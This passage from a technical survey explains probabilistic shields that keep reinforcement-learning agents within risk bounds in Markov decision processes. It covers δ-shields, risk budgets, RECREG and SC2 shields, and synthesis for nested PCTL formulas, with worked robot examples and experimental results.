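A δ-shield has the same weakness. With δ = 0.5, it allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk, so it also lets the agent take both risky actions. In some MDPs, a single action is enough to break the bound. With δ = 0.25 and a bound of 0.1, an agent could choose an action with a risk of 0.2 over one with a risk of 0.1. Heck and colleagues construct such an MDP for every δ and every bound strictly between 0 and 1.

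A shield can do better if it takes the past into account. With a bound of 0.2 on the whole run, it can allow the risky action in stage 2 only if the agent took the safe action in stage 1, since the total risk is then 0.19.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

The original shield of Alshiekh and colleagues makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for any bound strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can do both, even if it remembers the whole run.

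In their example, which has a bound of 0.5, a fair coin toss sends the agent to a left or a right room. In either room, the agent can walk out safely or jump, and a jump always causes an accident. The proof has three premises:

1. The shield's decision depends only on the run so far and on the choice that the agent now proposes. The shield has no information about what the agent would do in the other room.
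2. With the shield in place, every policy has a total risk of at most 0.5.
3. If a policy's own total risk is at most 0.5, the shield never changes its choices.

A policy that jumps in the left room and walks out of the right one has an accident with probability 0.5, so by premise 3 the shield must allow its jump. The same is true of a policy that jumps only in the right room.

Another policy jumps in both rooms. In the left room, its run so far and proposed action are the same as those of the policy that jumps only there, so by premise 1 the shield must also allow this jump. The same reasoning applies in the right room. The shield therefore never intervenes, and the agent has an accident with probability 1, which contradicts premise 2.

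Changing the probabilities of the first step gives an example for any other bound. With a bound of 0.1, the first step could lead to each room with probability 0.1 and straight to safety otherwise. Jumping in one room then gives a total risk of 0.1, and jumping in both gives 0.2.

The conflict disappears when the bound is 0. A policy has zero risk only if every action it might take in every situation it might reach has zero risk. The shield can check each action separately, because safe behaviour in the right room cannot make up for a jump in the left one. Blocking every action with a positive risk therefore makes all policies safe and affects only policies that were unsafe. With a positive bound, the agent can take the permitted risk in one room or the other, and the shield observes only one of them.

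The proof also fails without premise 1. A program that can read the agent's entire policy can compute the policy's total risk on the resulting Markov chain and intervene only if that risk exceeds the bound. It has to repeat the computation whenever the policy changes.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield that observes only one run has to assume how the agent behaves in the others. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes the agent behaves as safely as possible everywhere else, and the pessimistic shield assumes it behaves as dangerously as possible.

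Let xmin(s) and xmax(s) be the lowest and highest risks that any policy can have from state s. A choice d assigns a probability to each action. Let riskmin(s, d) be the average action risk of d, which assumes the safest behaviour afterwards, and let riskmax(s, d) be the corresponding average under the most dangerous behaviour. The shields keep a running total of one of these two sums:

incurred risk = Σₖ wₖ · (riskmin(sₖ, dₖ) − xmin(sₖ))

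incurred safety = Σₖ wₖ · (xmax(sₖ) − riskmax(sₖ, dₖ))

Each sum covers the steps of the current run, including the choice the agent is now proposing. The weight wₖ is the probability that the run follows the path it took to step k, given the agent's choices. A risk that the agent takes only in a rare situation therefore adds little to the sum.

The optimistic shield allows a choice if the incurred risk is at most the bound minus the initial state's xmin. The pessimistic shield allows a choice only if the incurred safety is at least the initial state's xmax minus the bound. When its condition fails, each shield restricts the agent to the safest actions.

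In the three-stage example, suppose the bound is 0.2 and the agent picks the safe or the risky action in stage 1 with probability 0.5 each. For the optimistic shield, the average action risk is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.145. The lowest risk is 0.1, so the incurred risk is 0.045. This is below the limit of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the shield allows the choice.

For the pessimistic shield, the highest risk in stage 1 is 0.271. If the agent behaves as dangerously as possible in stage 2, its risk is 0.19 after the safe action and 0.271 after the risky one, an average of 0.2305. The incurred safety is 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405. This is below the required 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, so the shield replaces the choice with the safe action.

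**What the optimistic shield misses.** Suppose the same agent always takes the risky action in stage 2.

| Situation | Weight | Added risk | Incurred risk so far | Within the limit of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stage 1, random choice | 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 | yes |
| stage 2, after the safe action | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.09 | yes |
| stage 2, after the risky action | 0.45 | 0.0405 | 0.0855 | yes |

The shield never intervenes, but the agent's total risk is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.271 = 0.2305. A run passes through stage 2 only once, after either the safe or the risky action, so no run contains all three added risks. The three added risks sum to 0.1305, the difference between the total risk and the lowest possible risk of 0.1.

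None of these terms can be negative, so the incurred risk of a single run never exceeds the policy's true excess. The optimistic shield therefore never interferes with a safe policy. Its safety guarantee is weak because the choices executed along each run match those of at least one safe policy, but that policy may differ between runs.

The pessimistic shield keeps every policy within the bound. It intervenes only when the agent's choices so far are also consistent with some unsafe policy. After it forces the safe action in stage 1, the incurred safety is 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081. This is above 0.071, so the agent may take the risky action in stage 2, for a total risk of 0.19. In the two-room example, however, the shield blocks both jumps and leaves the whole allowance of 0.5 unused.

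### Saturated shields

In the two-room example, a shield that allows jumps in the left room and blocks them in the right room is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. Heck and colleagues call such a shield *saturated*. A shield that allows jumps only in the right room is also saturated. There are infinitely many shields between these two, since for any p from 0 to 1 a shield could allow jumps with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right.

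None of these shields is more permissive than another, because each allows some safe policies that the others block. The best choice for the designer depends on where taking a risk brings the most reward.

Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield if some policy meets the bound. For MDPs with cycles, their proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no method for finding such a shield. They therefore construct safe shields that become more permissive as they process more data.

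The offline construction uses a log of situations and the choices an agent made in them. A program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through the log. For each entry, it provisionally allows the choice, together with the earlier choices that led to it, and computes the highest risk of any policy that the extended shield would allow. The program makes the extension permanent if this risk is within the bound and discards it otherwise.

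If the log of the two-room example lists the left jump first, the program accepts it because the highest risk is then 0.5. It then rejects the right jump, which would raise the highest risk to 1. If the log listed the right jump first, the program would accept that jump and reject the left one. Accepting an unimportant risky action early in the log can therefore make the program reject a valuable one later.

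**While the agent acts.** The online construction needs no log. It updates the shield with the agent's proposals after each episode, so the shield blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and may allow it in later episodes.

Updating the shield within an episode would be unsafe. Suppose an agent that would jump in either room if allowed has just reached the left one. The shield could allow the left jump immediately, since that jump alone is within the bound. But if the coin toss had led to the right room, the shield would have allowed the right jump for the same reason, so the agent would jump whatever the outcome of the toss.

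### How much the constructed shields allow

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a power management problem and two drone delivery tasks. The largest model had about 87,000 states. Each shield supervised a fixed policy for episodes of 50 steps, and the program built the offline shields from a million steps of that policy's behaviour.

The table gives results for agents that seek reward and ignore safety. Each of the last four columns lists the probability of an accident, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The additive δ-shield limits the difference between risks instead of their ratio.

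| Task | Bound | Risk without shield | Original shield | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% | 0.100, 20% |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.047, 84% | 0.050, 85% |
| Small drone task | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% |
| Large drone task | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% |

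The online and offline shields used most or all of the permitted risk and stayed within the bound. The additive δ-shield often behaved either like the original shield or as if there were no shield. In the large drone task, it stayed within the bound and was more permissive than the constructed shields, but its definition does not guarantee this. The pessimistic shield was too conservative on these tasks, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the additive δ-shield.

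The constructed shields need a lot of data because they treat every history separately. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final share of allowed choices after 40,000 steps. Heck and colleagues also tested a memoryless version, which uses only the current state, so each accepted choice applies more widely. It allowed 84 percent of choices in the power management task, almost as many as the offline shield, but only 24 percent in the small drone task.

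The online shield handled between 700 and 1,800 decisions per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the original shield. Most of the extra work is updating the shield and solving a small linear program for each decision to test whether the proposed choice is a mixture of choices already accepted.

### A risk budget that the agent divides

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also limits the risk of the whole run, but it lets the agent decide where to take that risk. It adds a number q to each state, the *risk budget*, which is the highest risk the agent may still take from that state onward. The initial budget is the bound on the risk of the whole run.

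At each step, the agent picks an action and also assigns a budget α(s′) to every state s′ that might come next. The shield accepts an action a in state s if two conditions hold:

Σ P(s, a, s′) · α(s′) ≤ q, summed over all s′

α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

Here β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from s′. The sum prevents the agent from allocating more risk than its budget, and the lower limit on α prevents it from assigning a state a risk lower than any policy can achieve. An unsafe state has β = 1, so the probability of entering it counts in full against the budget. If the agent picks actions at random, only the average risk over its actions has to fit the budget.

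In the three-stage example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the risky action in stage 1, the budget q₂ for stage 2 must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q₂ ≤ 0.2, so q₂ can be at most about 0.111. That is enough for the safe action but not for the risky one, which needs 0.19. If the agent takes the safe action in stage 1, it keeps the full 0.2 and can take the risky action in stage 2.

A budget can also grow. Suppose the robot starts with a budget of 0.1, and β equals the lowest risk in every state. The robot first takes the detour, which leads back to start with probability 0.5. It needs no budget at the goal, so it can assign all of what remains to start:

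| Position | Budget | Action | Largest budget for the next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.1 | detour | (0.1 − 0.01) / 0.5 = 0.18 at start |
| start | 0.18 | detour | (0.18 − 0.01) / 0.5 = 0.34 at start |
| start | 0.34 | shortcut | 0.34 at ledge |
| ledge | 0.34 | dash, with a risk of 0.3 | none needed at the goal |

After two failed detours, the robot may take the shortcut and dash. This does not exceed the bound, because the robot returns to start twice in a row with probability only 0.25, so its total risk is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.09. An absolute threshold of 0.1 on each action would always block the shortcut.

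The robot could also take the shortcut on the first step with probability up to 4/9 if it assigns the minimum budgets of 0.2 to ledge and 0.02 to start, since 4/9 × 0.2 + 5/9 × 0.02 = 0.1. In the implementation, the agent outputs two actions in order of preference. If the preferred action does not fit the budget but the alternative does, the shield chooses randomly between them, giving the preferred action as much probability as the budget permits.

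### Its safety and optimality theorems

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in the enlarged MDP reaches an unsafe state with probability at most the initial budget. Such a policy may depend on the remaining budget as well as the original state, so it can still act differently after different histories.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. With no steps left, an agent in a safe state has zero risk, which is at most q. Suppose the risk within n steps never exceeds the current budget. The risk within n + 1 steps is an average of the n-step risks from the next states, and each of these is at most the budget for that state. The shield ensures that the average of these budgets is at most q. The bound therefore holds for every n, and also in the limit.

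The theorem applies to any policy, including an untrained one, so the agent stays within the bound from its first episode. The bound applies to each episode separately, so with a bound of 0.01, 10,000 training episodes could still include about a hundred accidents.

If β is exactly the lowest risk, the best policy in the enlarged MDP earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original one, even when policies may depend on the past. If β is slightly too high, the agent may earn less. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this loss shrinks to zero as β approaches the lowest risk, if some policy has a total risk strictly below the bound. Without this margin, a tiny overestimate at the initial state could exceed the bound, and the shield would reject every policy.

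**Why the shield needs an upper bound on the lowest risk.** After four updates, plain value iteration estimates the ledge's lowest risk as 0.1875, but the true value is 0.2. Suppose the shield used this estimate with an initial budget of 0.19. It would let the robot take the shortcut and assign the ledge a budget of 0.19. Once there, the robot would need at least 0.5 × 0.1875 + 0.1 = 0.19375 for a careful step and 0.3 for a dash. Both exceed the budget, so the robot would have no allowed action.

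Interval iteration also provides an upper bound, which is 0.2125 for the ledge after four updates. With this bound, the shield blocks the shortcut in advance. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also require that one more update would not raise any of the values, which ensures that every state has at least one action that fits the budget.

Stopping interval iteration after four updates would make the shield too strict. The upper value for start is then 0.08125, so the shield could not enforce a bound of 0.05, although the detour alone has a risk of only 0.02. A few more updates solve this problem.

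### How the risk budget fits with the impossibility proof

The risk-budget shield makes every policy safe without excluding the best safe policy. The proof by Heck and colleagues does not rule this out, because the agent gives this shield more information than premise 1 permits. In the two-room example, the agent has to divide its budget of 0.5 before the coin toss. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5 and lets it jump only on the left, or it can do the reverse. It cannot assign 1 to both, so it cannot jump in both rooms.

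A policy that proposes only actions does not provide these budgets, and the shield cannot allow it unchanged without them. An engineer who knows the policy could compute its risk from each possible next state and use these risks as the budgets. The shield would then allow the policy unchanged if its total risk is within the bound. A learning agent has to discover good budgets by trial and error. If it assigns a budget of 0.5 to each room, it can jump with probability at most 0.5 in either one, even if jumping is rewarded only in the left one.

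### Experiments with the risk-budget shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combined their shield with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm that optimizes for safety only if the reward includes it. They compared this combination with ordinary PPO and with two algorithms that train the agent to satisfy a safety constraint. PPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty for violations and adjusts the penalty's weight during training, while constrained policy optimization (CPO) accounts for the constraint in each policy update.

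| Environment | States in the safety model | Risk bound per episode | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 |
| Colour bomb grid | 81 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Larger colour bomb grid | 900 | 0.05 | 250 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 | 0.01 | 600 |
| Pac-Man with one ghost | about 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

The shielded agent stayed within the bound throughout training in every environment. In the bomb and bridge grids, it reached or came very close to the maximum reward of 1. It learned slightly more slowly than ordinary PPO in most environments. The difference was much larger in the bridge grids, where an agent that ignores safety can head straight for the goal, while a safe agent has to find the bridge or a way around the lava. The shielded agent needed at most 100,000 training steps in every environment.

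CPO and PPO-Lagrangian appeared to learn the constraints, but the shielded agent earned significantly more reward in every environment. To test whether the strict bounds caused this difference, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues raised them to 0.5. CPO then reached the best policy in the smaller bomb grid and in media streaming, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian failed to converge in either. Neither algorithm converged within a million steps in the bridge grids or the larger bomb grid.

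The comparison favours the shield because it starts with the safety probabilities, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian have to learn from violations. The results therefore show the value of a known safety model more than they show that one learning algorithm is better than another.

### A separate limit for each step

The agent does not have to manage a budget if the designer fixes a sequence of risk limits in advance. Goodall and Belardinelli take this approach in RECREG, which has an exact mode for known transition probabilities. At step t, the shield allows the agent's action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below the limit εₜ.

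Their theorem requires the backup policy to have a risk below the total bound ε from every initial state, and the limits ε₀, ε₁, ε₂ and so on to add up to at most ε. The whole run is then unsafe with probability at most ε, whatever policy the agent follows.

For an episode of T steps, every limit can be ε/T. For an endless run, the limits must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest εₜ = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²), where π is the number 3.14…. With ε = 0.1, the first three limits are about 0.061, 0.015 and 0.007.

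The theorem is incorrect without a further condition, because its proof does not count the risk that arises while the backup policy is acting. Suppose ε is 0.1 and an episode has two steps, each with a risk limit of 0.05. On the first step, every action causes an accident with probability 0.09. This exceeds the limit, so the backup policy acts, but its action carries the same risk. On the second step, the backup policy would be safe, but the shield allows the agent's proposed action, which has a risk of 0.049. Both conditions of the theorem hold, yet the total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.049 ≈ 0.135, which exceeds ε.

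The shield does give a slightly weaker guarantee, that the total risk is at most the backup policy's risk from the initial state plus the sum of the limits. While the backup policy acts, its risk stays the same on average, because the risk in each state is the average of the risks in the next states. When the shield allows an action at step t, the backup policy's average risk over the next states is below εₜ, so it can exceed the risk in the current state by at most εₜ.

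The repair is to make the limits add up to at most ε − b, where b is the backup policy's initial risk. If the backup policy can avoid all risk, b is 0 and the original theorem holds.

**Equal limits are strict.** Dividing ε = 0.1 equally over ten steps gives each step a limit of 0.01. Even the detour has a risk of 0.02, so the shield would reject every action the robot proposed at start or on the ledge. The robot would follow its backup policy until it reached the goal or fell. The risk-budget shield, by contrast, lets the robot dash after two failed detours.

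Goodall and Belardinelli find equal limits too conservative in practice and describe an alternative that tracks a remaining budget. After each step, the program subtracts only the immediate risk of a violation, r, from the budget, q, then divides by 1 − r because the agent has survived. The new budget is (q − r) / (1 − r). Every safe successor gets this same budget, whereas the risk-budget shield lets the agent choose a different one for each.

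The theorem does not cover this rule, because its limits can add up to far more than ε. Suppose the robot has a budget of 0.1 and can climb to a place where it ends up on the ledge with probability 0.25 and on a wide platform with probability 0.75. On the platform, it can continue without risk or take an action with a risk of 0.09. The climb has a risk of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and no immediate danger, so the shield allows it and the budget stays at 0.1. The shield then also allows the risky action on the platform, which brings the total risk to 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.1175, above the budget. The risk-budget shield would reserve 0.2 for the ledge, which leaves at most about 0.067 for the platform, so it would block the risky action.

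Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG's exact mode with the risk-budget shield in four environments. Higher rewards are better, including in media streaming, where all rewards are negative or zero.

| Environment | Required safety | RECREG: reward | RECREG: safety | Risk budget: reward | Risk budget: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.978 |
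| Larger colour bomb grid | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

Each method's average safety fell below the requirement in one environment, but by no more than the reported uncertainty. RECREG earned more reward in all four environments, but also took more risk in media streaming. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute its advantage to the agent's simpler decisions. With RECREG, the agent picks only an action. With the risk-budget shield, it must also choose a budget for every possible next state, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The optimality theorem guarantees that an excellent policy exists in the enlarged MDP, but a learning algorithm may not find it in the available training time.

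## Enforcing nested PCTL formulas

The shields described so far bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state. A nested formula can also limit how often an agent enters situations where it is likely to reach an unsafe state, whether or not it actually reaches one. To enforce such a formula, a shield needs a single policy that meets both the inner and outer bounds, and finding one is much harder than checking the formula.

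### One policy has to meet both bounds

Consider this requirement for the robot on the ledge:

P≥0.7(P≥0.8(G ¬unsafe) U≤2 goal)

The robot must have at least a 0.7 probability of reaching the goal within two steps and, until then, visiting only states from which it has at least a 0.8 probability of never falling.

Suppose a program solves the inner formula first and accepts any policy that achieves it. A robot that is always careful has a 0.8 chance of never falling, so the ledge satisfies the inner formula. The program then solves the outer formula, again over all policies. If the robot takes a careful step and then dashes if it is still on the ledge, it reaches the goal within two steps with probability 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75, so the program reports success. But this policy has only a 0.75 chance of never falling, which violates the inner bound. Only a robot that is careful at every step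 meets the inner bound, and it reaches the goal within two steps with probability 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, which is below the outer bound, so no policy satisfies the requirement.

Checking takes polynomial time because each P ranges over all policies separately, so a program can solve the subformulas one after another. A designer might instead ask whether the whole formula holds in the Markov chain of every policy. *Controller Synthesis and Verification for Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera, 2008) treats this question as the dual of *synthesis*, the search for a policy that satisfies a formula. Every policy satisfies Φ exactly when no policy satisfies ¬Φ, so the two questions are equally hard. The two readings of "every policy" agree if the formula has only one P.

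Even when both bounds concern safety, the safest policy can be the wrong one. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, show this with an example, which the following version simplifies. The requirement is:

P≥7/12(G P≥7/12(G ¬unsafe))

An agent has two actions. The *immediate* gamble causes an accident with probability 1/3 and otherwise leads to permanent safety. The *delayed* gamble leads to permanent safety with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a junction, from which the probability of an accident is 1/2.

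| Action | Probability of never having an accident | Probability of always having at least a 7/12 chance of staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| delayed | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| immediate | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The chance of staying safe from the junction is only 1/2, so every run through it counts against the outer bound. The delayed gamble violates the requirement even though it causes fewer accidents than the immediate one, which satisfies it. A designer should therefore use such a formula only if being in a dangerous situation is itself bad, for example because a person then has to take over.

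### How hard it is to find a policy

The difficulty of synthesis depends on whether the policy may use memory or randomness. *Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, Größer and colleagues, 2004) examines the different types of policy and proves that synthesis for PCTL is NP-hard. For policies with neither memory nor randomness, it is NP-complete. A program can check any proposed policy in polynomial time by building its Markov chain, but no known method avoids an exponential search in the worst case. According to *On the Markovian Randomized Strategy of Controller*, Baier and colleagues left the problem open for the other types.

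Even a policy without memory can benefit from choosing actions at random. At start, the formula P>0(X ledge) ∧ P>0(X goal) requires that the robot could reach either the ledge or the goal in one step. The shortcut always leads to the ledge and the detour never does, so only a random choice between them satisfies the formula. Kučera and Stražovský, in *On the Controller Synthesis for Finite-State Markov Decision Processes*, express the existence of a suitable memoryless random policy as a statement about real numbers, with one variable for each action probability. Algorithms can decide all statements of this kind, and for MDPs the method needs only polynomial space.

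Such a policy may need irrational probabilities, even when the formula contains only simple fractions. *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2006) gives a formula that forces three action probabilities to satisfy xy = yz = zx = 1/2, and the only solution is x = y = z = √½.

With memory, synthesis for full PCTL is undecidable. The proof by Brázdil and colleagues makes the policy simulate a machine with two counters, which is powerful enough to run any computer program. The policy writes out the machine's computation, and the formula checks that each step follows from the one before. The hard part is comparing counter values. In the simplified construction that they use to explain the idea, the policy represents two whole numbers I and J by how often it chooses certain branches, and the probability of a particular event is then

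1/2 + 1/2ᴵ⁺⁴ − 1/2ᴶ⁺⁴

This equals 1/2 exactly when I = J, so a probability bound can test whether two counters agree. The 2006 proof shows that this problem is undecidable, and *Strategy Synthesis for Global Window PCTL* (Bordais, Busatto-Gaston and Guha, 2022) also describes it that way, although Ohlmann and colleagues list its complexity as unknown.

The table gives the results for an MDP. A qualitative formula is one whose only probability bounds are 0 and 1.

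| Formula | Memory | Randomness | Finding a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| any PCTL | none | no | NP-complete |
| any PCTL | none | yes | NP-hard, solvable in polynomial memory |
| any PCTL | finite, but of any size | yes or no | undecidable |
| any PCTL | unlimited | yes or no | undecidable, even given a solver for the halting problem |
| qualitative PCTL | none | yes or no | NP-complete |
| qualitative PCTL | unlimited | yes or no | EXPTIME-complete |

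If a policy may use any finite amount of memory, a program can try ever larger policies until it finds one that satisfies the formula, but the search never ends if none exists. Fixing the memory in advance avoids this problem. *Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* (2017) does this for the larger logic PCTL\*, so the program only has to find the policy's choice of actions.

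The result for qualitative formulas with unlimited memory comes from the 2008 paper, and it is surprising because some of these formulas require infinite memory. In an example from the 2006 paper, an agent must have a positive chance of running forever while always remaining in danger of stopping. It can keep a score that rises by 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise falls by 1. When the score is zero, and only then, it takes an action that stops the run with probability 1/4. The run then continues forever with probability 2/3, but a stop always remains possible. The score has no upper limit, so tracking it takes infinite memory. No strategy with finite memory would work, because the chance of stopping could not keep shrinking towards zero while remaining positive, so the agent would eventually stop or lose the possibility of stopping.

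Bordais and colleagues study formulas that require a short-horizon property to hold throughout a run, similar to the renewed guarantee discussed earlier. Synthesis for these formulas is decidable for deterministic policies but undecidable in general.

### Safety rules that need a memory

Most shields that use PCTL avoid these problems because they enforce a single bound on the probability of reaching unsafe states. This still covers many requirements, since "unsafe" can depend on the past. A *regular safety property* is a rule whose violations a finite automaton can detect by reading the labels along a run. The 2026 tutorial by Goodall and colleagues calls such a property a monitor when a program combines it with an MDP for shielding.

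Suppose the robot may not fall and may not spend more than two steps in a row on the ledge. The automaton needs four states: off the ledge, first step on it, second step in a row, and violation. As for an LTL formula, a program pairs each state of the MDP with each state of the automaton. The robot moves with the same probabilities as before, and the automaton moves according to the label of the robot's new state. Enforcing the rule now means avoiding every pair that contains "violation", and the action risks on the ledge become:

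| Position | Careful | Dash |
|---|---|---|
| first step on the ledge | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.25 | 0.3 |
| second step in a row | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.3 |

The robot is now safest if it takes one careful step and then dashes. A δ-shield with δ = 0.8 allows both actions on the first step and blocks the careful action on the second. The shield needs no new algorithm, but it has to run the automaton alongside the agent.

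If the MDP has N states and M transitions and the automaton has Q states, the paired model has up to N · Q states and M · Q transitions. A monitor with ten states could turn the million-state MDP into one with 10 million states and 200 million transitions, so each pass would take ten times as long. Each additional monitor multiplies the size again, as in the LTL example with ten rooms.

This reduction does not work for nested formulas in general. An automaton reads only the current run, but whether P≥0.8(G ¬unsafe) holds in a state depends on all the runs possible from that state, and therefore on the policy's future choices.

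### Continuing PCTL

Ohlmann and colleagues define a part of PCTL for which they can search for a policy with memory and randomness. It uses the "weak until" W. The formula Φ₁ W Φ₂ is true if Φ₁ U Φ₂ is true or if Φ₁ holds forever. *Continuing PCTL* (CPCTL) has this grammar:

Φ ::= a | ¬a | Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ | P≥p(φ)

φ ::= Φ₁ W (Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂)

In every path formula, Φ₁ must still hold at the moment Φ₂ becomes true. If Φ₂ is never true, the path formula means "always Φ₁". CPCTL can therefore express ordinary avoidance, several avoidance bounds at once, and nested bounds such as the 7/12 requirement. Ohlmann and colleagues prove that some CPCTL formulas are not equivalent to any PCTL formula without nesting.

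The grammar has no "or", no "next", no step limits and no ordinary "until". Without ordinary "until", a designer can't require the robot to reach the goal with probability 0.9, because W is also true if the robot waits safely forever. The renewed guarantee is also outside the fragment, because it has a step limit and needs "or" to exempt failed states. Adding "or", "next" and the unrestricted W gives *safe PCTL*. Ohlmann and colleagues describe the decidability of synthesis for safe PCTL as open.

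### Sets of profiles

Ordinary value iteration stores one number per state. This is not enough for a nested formula because, as with the two gambles, one choice can be better for the inner probability and another for the outer. CPCTL-VI, the algorithm of Ohlmann and colleagues, therefore stores a set of *profiles* for each state. A profile contains a truth value for every state subformula and a probability for every path subformula, all achieved by the same policy.

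In the 7/12 example, the delayed gamble gives the initial state an inner probability of 3/4 and an outer probability of 1/2, so the inner formula is true and the whole formula is false. The immediate gamble gives 2/3 for both, so both formulas are true. Each profile is better than the other in at least one entry, so the program keeps both.

To update a state's set, the program considers every way of choosing actions, possibly at random, and every way of picking one stored profile for each next state. Each combination produces a new profile by these rules:

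- Labels, ¬ and ∧ are evaluated as usual.
- P≥p(φ) is true if the profile's probability for φ is at least p.
- The probability of Φ₁ W (Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂) is 0 if Φ₁ is false and 1 if Φ₁ and Φ₂ are both true. Otherwise, it is the average of the probabilities in the chosen next profiles.

The program then discards every profile that another one matches or beats in all entries.

To initialize the iteration, the program takes each path formula, ignores the probability bounds in Φ₁ and keeps only its conditions on labels. If a policy can satisfy these conditions forever with probability 1 from a state, the formula's probability starts at 1 in that state. All other probabilities start at 0. In the robot example, the probability of G ¬unsafe starts at 1 only in goal.

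At every stage, all stored profiles are achievable, so the program can stop as soon as the initial state has a profile that satisfies the formula. The resulting policy uses the current profile as its memory. It picks actions as recorded for that profile, then switches to the profile chosen for the next state.

The algorithm can fail when a policy meets a threshold exactly. In the ledge example, the iteration computes safety probabilities of 0.7, 0.75, 0.775, 0.7875 and so on, which approach 0.8 but never reach it. The program therefore never confirms P≥0.8(G ¬unsafe), although the careful policy satisfies it. Ohlmann and colleagues prove that CPCTL-VI finds a policy if some policy would still satisfy the formula after a slight increase in every bound. The theorem gives no limit on the number of rounds, and the algorithm runs forever if no policy satisfies the formula.

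The tests used two small grids in which a robot has to reach a goal without sliding over the edge. The ground is more slippery on the left than on the right. The inner formula required at least a 0.6 chance of avoiding the edges until the goal, and the program maximized the probability of always having that chance. In the 7-by-7 grid, the best policy used the right corridor, which led to more accidents on average than the left one but put the robot in high-risk states less often, as in the example of the two gambles. There was no earlier algorithm for such formulas to use as a comparison.

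### The SC2 shield

CPCTL-VI finds a safe policy but ignores rewards. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, KR 2026) turns the profiles into a shield for a learning agent. It generalizes the risk-budget shield, which corresponds to the formula P≥p(G ¬unsafe), where the budget is 1 minus the profile's probability.

Before training, a program computes a set V(s) of permitted profiles for each state s. The set must be *inductive*, meaning the update rules can produce every profile in V(s) from profiles in the sets of the next states. (The paper's definition reverses this inclusion. Taken literally, it would accept a set that assigns perfect safety to every state.) During a run, the agent's state includes its current profile. At each step, the agent proposes a probability for each action and a profile for each possible next state. The shield accepts the proposal if all the next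 profiles are in the permitted sets and their averages are at least the probabilities in the current profile.

Suppose the agent facing the two gambles starts with a profile in which both promised probabilities are 7/12. If it takes the delayed gamble with probability x, the outer probability is x · 1/2 + (1 − x) · 2/3, which is at least 7/12 as long as x is at most 1/2. The shield therefore allows the agent to take the delayed gamble up to half the time. If the agent proposes a higher probability, SC2 mixes the proposal with a choice known to be safe until the result is acceptable.

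Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every shielded policy satisfies the formula, including the random policies that the agent follows during training. Like the proof for the risk-budget shield, this one uses induction to show that the actual probabilities are never below those in the profile. They also prove that the best shielded policy earns as much reward as the best policy that satisfies the formula, provided that V contains every achievable profile. Value iteration in general only approximates the set of achievable profiles, so the agent cannot use a policy that needs a missing profile.

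The experiments used the learning algorithm PPO and the formula P≥q(G P≥0.6(G ¬unsafe)), with q = 0.5 and q = 0.9. The formula requires that, with probability at least q, the agent always has at least a 60 percent chance of staying safe.

| Environment | Size | Unsafe | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | buffer for 20 packets, plus a counter | more than half of an episode's steps at the fast rate | 3 |
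| Colour bomb grid | 15 × 15 cells | bomb cells | 3 |
| Small Pac-Man | 8 × 10 cells, one ghost | contact with the ghost | 3 |
| Pac-Man | 15 × 19 cells, one ghost, more than 100,000 states | contact with the ghost | 5 |

Media streaming also shows how a monitor multiplies the number of states. The buffer has 21 possible levels, and the counter needs 22 values (0 to 21) for a 40-step episode. The product has 21 × 22 = 462 states, which is the size of the media-streaming model in the risk-budget experiments.

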